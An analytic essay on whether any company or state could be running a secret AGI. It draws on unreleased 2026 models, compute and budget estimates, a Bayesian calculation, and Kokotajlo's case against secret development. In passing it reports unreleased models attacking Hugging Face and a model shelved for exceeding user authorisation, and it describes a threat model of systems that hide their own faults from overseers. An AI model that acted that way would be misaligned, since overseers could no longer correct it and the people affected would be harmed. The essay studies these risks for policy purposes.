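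The claim that a secret programme can't fall behind is the most persuasive of the four, but reading published research is not enough to keep up. Chinese developers also read everything American companies publish, and their models have trailed by an average of seven months, largely because they have less compute. American companies also now keep many of their methods secret. An agency could steal those methods, but that would only bring it level with the company it stole from.

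Long leads are also expensive. The final training run for Meta's replica of GPT-3 cost one-seventh as much as the original had two years earlier. If costs always fell at that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2025 would have cost about 130 times as much ($13 billion) in 2020 and about 17,000 times as much ($1.7 trillion) in 2015. The 2015 figure is nearly half of what the US government spent that year. The rate comes from a single pair of models, so the exact figures are unreliable. But much of the fall came from better chips, so a programme ten years ahead would have needed to develop better chips in secret, as well as better software.

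Whether a slight lead is enough depends on the definition of AGI, and by the one in OpenAI's charter it would not be.

The argument therefore neither proves nor rules out that someone has a secret AGI. The owner could be a known developer whose best model is ahead of its products, or a state or unknown group that is ahead of every known developer. The evidence on these two possibilities is very different.

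### Models that developers have not released

Developers certainly have more capable models than the ones they have released, and the events of 2026 give some idea of how large the gap is. The table shows what outsiders can reconstruct about five models.

| Model | Known to exist by | What happened next | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | Selected partners got it on 7 April, and the public got a successor in June | 6 weeks, then 9 more |
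| GPT-6 Astra | 10 August | Limited launch on 3 September | At least 3½ weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | OpenAI shelved it and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | Nearly 2 months |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September | Still unreleased on 24 November | At least 8 weeks |
| Research version of Claude | 20 November | Still unreleased on 24 November | Unknown |

Most of these gaps are minimums, because a model exists for some time before anyone outside hears of it.

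Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model looked so capable early in training that the company held a 24-hour safety review, its first of this kind, before letting staff use it widely. Anthropic then decided against a general release, mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself, and gave it only to organisations that maintain important software. In June, Anthropic (2026) described a newer model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Ordinary customers use the Fable line.

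Astra was publicly known before its launch. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused parts of its work on the model but still planned to release it. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. The public version lacked Astra's full cyber capabilities. Two months later, OpenAI gave vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, which is built to find and exploit security flaws, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports. So the public can't always use all of a model's capabilities when it launches.

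OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A model can therefore stay unreleased because it is worse than its developer wants, rather than because it is far better than anything on sale. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems for a time. A pause like this delays the next model, but it doesn't widen the gap between the company's internal models and the ones it sells.

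The mathematics model is harder to dismiss. It produced OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and the company published 722 manuscripts from it in October. The Riemann proof followed in November, and Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Claude for it.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubt these can be released safely. Some people in the field want to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The sources are anonymous and "far more powerful" is imprecise, though the mathematics makes the claim easier to believe. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026)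 notes that neither company has announced a general halt to releases.

Mills writes that no internal model yet far surpasses human intellect in virtually every field. That is the threshold for superintelligence, so her statement doesn't rule out that one of these models is an AGI. One could well qualify by Mollick's standard, which he thought Fable 5.2 almost met.

Secret AGI is much less likely by the charter's standard, because AI still mostly assists people even inside the companies, where staff can use unreleased models, and it often fails when working alone. In April, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could not compress two years of AI progress into one, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

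### How long a company could keep it quiet

In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. Most of the gaps in the table are shorter, but they are minimums, so they don't contradict his guess.

Unreleased models have become known in at least three ways. Employees talk to reporters, as Mills's sources did. Models cause incidents, as when unreleased ones attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. People also want credit for discoveries. Alpöge posted his proof on his own website after asking someone he called "Dario", apparently Anthropic's chief executive, whether he could announce it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as saying that "there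 was a constraint to respect", which he did not explain. A company that wanted to hide such a model would have to stop its mathematicians from claiming credit for major results.

Kokotajlo thinks it will get easier to keep such secrets. He expects companies to divide their staff into small groups, so that only a few teams and the leadership know what the latest system can do. He also expects an AGI to do much of the research itself, so that the project needs fewer people than earlier secret projects such as Google's Dragonfly, a censored search engine, and Maven, which analysed military drone footage. Both became public in 2018.

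A company could plausibly hide an AGI for some months. Hiding one for several years would be much harder, because the company would have to give up most of the income from selling it while competitors only weeks or months behind caught up.

### The traces a state programme should leave

A state ahead of every developer would need chips, electricity, staff and money, and each of these is hard to hide in large quantities.

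Fried reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at a single site. At roughly $40,000 and 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, 100,000 GPUs would cost $4 billion and draw 150 megawatts. The largest AI data centre in operation, which belongs to xAI, draws about 946 megawatts by Epoch AI's estimate, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The NSA designed its Utah data centre for only 65 megawatts, and journalists still wrote about it before it opened.

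Large technology companies also spend far more than intelligence agencies. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, by a *Financial Times* count after their first-quarter results. That is nearly seven times the official US intelligence total for the 2024 fiscal year, which was about $106 billion ($76.5 billion for the national programme and $29.8 billion for the military one). The intelligence money also has to pay for satellites, listening stations and spies' salaries.

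However, a secret programme would only have to match one training run, not the whole industry, which builds most of its data centres to serve customers. Four billion dollars is about 4% of the US intelligence budget, and the United States has hidden projects of that size before. A single site drawing 150 megawatts might pass for an ordinary data centre.

A large lead would be hard to hide. If the frontier's training compute grows fourfold every year, a programme two years ahead through scale alone would need 16 times as much compute as Astra, or 1.6 million GPUs. They would cost $64 billion, about 60% of the whole intelligence budget, and draw 2.4 gigawatts, two and a half times as much as xAI's site. The programme could use a quarter as many chips and train for four times as long, but that would use up some of its lead.

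An order for more than a million of those chips would also be hard to hide. A handful of companies design and make nearly all advanced chips, and they were selling everything they could produce, so a secret order would delay deliveries to other customers, who count their chips carefully. China would have to get the chips past American export controls as well.

Staff are perhaps the weakest trace a secret project would leave. American physicists helped give away the atomic bomb project when they stopped publishing, but AI researchers at private companies now publish so little that their silence would not be evidence of one. A secret project may also need few researchers, since the core team for GPT-3 had 25 people.

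Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, conclude that a state probably couldn't keep a superintelligence project secret, given the scale required. They also expect such a project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but that seems doubtful, because satellite photographs of a data centre can't show which model is training inside it. A government could hide a project in the data centres of a well-known company, leaving no unexplained chips or power stations to find. But the company's staff would know about the project, and models much like the ones they'd be working on have repeatedly become public knowledge.

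### Governments as customers

The public evidence about classified use of AI fits this picture better than one in which a government is far ahead of the companies. Anthropic announced models for US national security agencies in June 2025 and said agencies were already using them in classified settings. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network, and by May it was reportedly one of eight companies allowed to do so. Anthropic let government organisations test Mythos Preview, and in August OpenAI promised to work with governments and safety institutes on models like Astra.

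An army that already had a much better system would have less reason to buy commercial models. Such purchases are only moderate evidence against a secret AGI, because people running secret programmes often hide them from the rest of their own government. Harry Truman was vice president in early 1945 and learned the details of the atomic bomb project only after he became president. The Pentagon might also buy commercial models for everyday work even if another agency had something better.

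Classified contracts could, however, give governments a model with weaker restrictions than the public version. Such a model might be far more useful to a military hacker, even if its weights were almost the same.

### How much the missing evidence should count

Nobody has publicly shown traces of a state programme more advanced than the AI developers' own work. The more likely such a programme would be to leave visible traces, the more this should lower the estimated probability that one exists. The calculation below illustrates this with invented numbers.

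Suppose that before looking for traces, someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a state or unknown group has a secret AGI. If there is none, the chance of seeing no trace is 95%, not 100%, because an innocent purchase of chips or a false rumour can look like one. If *u* is the chance that a real secret AGI would go unseen, Bayes' rule gives:

P(secret AGI | no trace) = (0.05 × u) / (0.05 × u + 0.95 × 0.95)

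If *u* is 10%, the numerator is 0.005 and the denominator is 0.9075, so the probability falls from 5% to about 0.6%. If *u* is 90%, it falls only to about 4.7%. The last column repeats the calculation for a starting probability of 30%.

| Chance that a secret AGI would go unseen | Starting from 5% | Starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 4% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 18% |
| 90% | 4.7% | 29% |

If a secret AGI would be easy to hide, finding no traces of one does little to settle disagreement about whether it exists. But the lack of traces can't be a reason to believe in a secret AGI, because it would raise the probability only if traces were more likely to appear without a secret programme than with one.

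### Industrial scale or one cheap idea

Whether *u* is nearer 10% or 90% depends mainly on what it takes to build an AGI.

One argument that AGI requires industrial scale is that the best models have come from companies with enormous amounts of compute, and developers with a tenth as much have stayed behind them, even using distillation. If AGI comes from the same methods on a larger scale, a secret programme would need most of what a frontier company needs, and *u* would be low.

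However, the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence does not have to use as much power as a town. The first successful project can also be far bigger than necessary, as the Manhattan Project's uranium plants were. Adding one sentence to a language model's prompt once greatly improved its arithmetic. A comparably simple discovery about learning might fit on a few pages, and a dozen people could keep it secret.

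The brain shows that an efficient design exists, but not that anyone has found it. A group with 1,000 GPUs would need a method 100 times as efficient as OpenAI's to match a run on 100,000 of them in the same time. The less computing power a method takes to test, the more easily somebody else can find it, and the companies' researchers have strong reasons to look. An AGI that needed little computing power would therefore be easy to hide, but its owner probably couldn't stay the only one to have it for long.

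The same calculation can combine both views. Suppose that if a secret AGI exists, there is an 80% chance that it needed industrial scale, in which case *u* is 10%, and a 20% chance that it came from an idea that was cheap to carry out, in which case *u* is 90%. Overall *u* is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 26%, and a starting estimate of 5% falls to 1.4%. If a secret AGI existed and nobody had noticed it, the chance that it came from a cheap idea would be 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or 69%, even though that route was initially less likely.

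Using the system would also risk exposing it. Someone might notice the results if an AGI designed weapons, traded shares or wrote research papers, but its owner would gain little by leaving it idle.

### Arguments over keeping AGI secret

Kokotajlo thinks that an AGI project is likely to be secret by default, and that this would be dangerous. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects the project's owners to hide it because they fear that disclosure would cause a public backlash, speed up competitors or get the project shut down. The Manhattan Project hid from Congress partly to avoid being shut down.

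Under such secrecy, he argues, a few dozen people would have to judge whether the system was trustworthy. Some faults lead a system to prevent anyone from noticing or fixing them, and in a system more capable than its makers, one such fault could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Even if the system worked as intended, its owners would have unprecedented power. They might use it to take over a government, or only to avoid being tried for reckless decisions.

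He used to favour secrecy because he thought openness would start a race, which would be won by whoever cut the most corners on safety or used AGI most aggressively. He changed his mind because he now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out through spying even if the American public doesn't. He points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

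His proposals would make the system's abilities public without giving away its weights:

- Chief executives would promise not to train an AGI in secret.
- Once a model reached agreed scores, its developer would publish the best results of all its internal models.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers would have monitored access to the models in use inside the company.
- The developer would publish its argument that the system was safe, and employees could criticise it in public without asking permission.

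He admits that these measures would tell some dangerous people things sooner, and he is not confident in the details.

The case for secrecy is stronger than he allows. Proof that AGI was possible could persuade a hesitant government to spend ten times as much, even if rivals are already racing hard, just as Hiroshima led the Soviet Union to expand its bomb programme. A state that expected a rival to gain a decisive military advantage from its system might even attack the rival's data centres before the system was finished. Katzke and Futerman take this danger seriously, but they see it as a reason not to race at all, partly because they doubt that secrecy would work.

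Selling access also carries risks. Competitors can train on the model's answers, and OpenAI says it is seeing more attempts to do this. A model that can break into most computers could also do a great deal of harm before anyone repaired them. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that restricting Mythos Preview sounded necessary because the software industry needed time to prepare.

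But these are mostly arguments for restricting who can use a model, not for hiding that it exists. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and still published more than 200 pages about it. The main exception is the argument for keeping secret that AGI is possible, because announcing a model would reveal that even if nobody outside the company could use it. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", which supports outside scrutiny even of models a company never sells.

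Anthropic disclosed Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff began using it, and the most capable model in the company's latest risk report was the weaker Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo's proposal for publishing internal scores would have let outsiders measure the gap between the two models before the disclosure.
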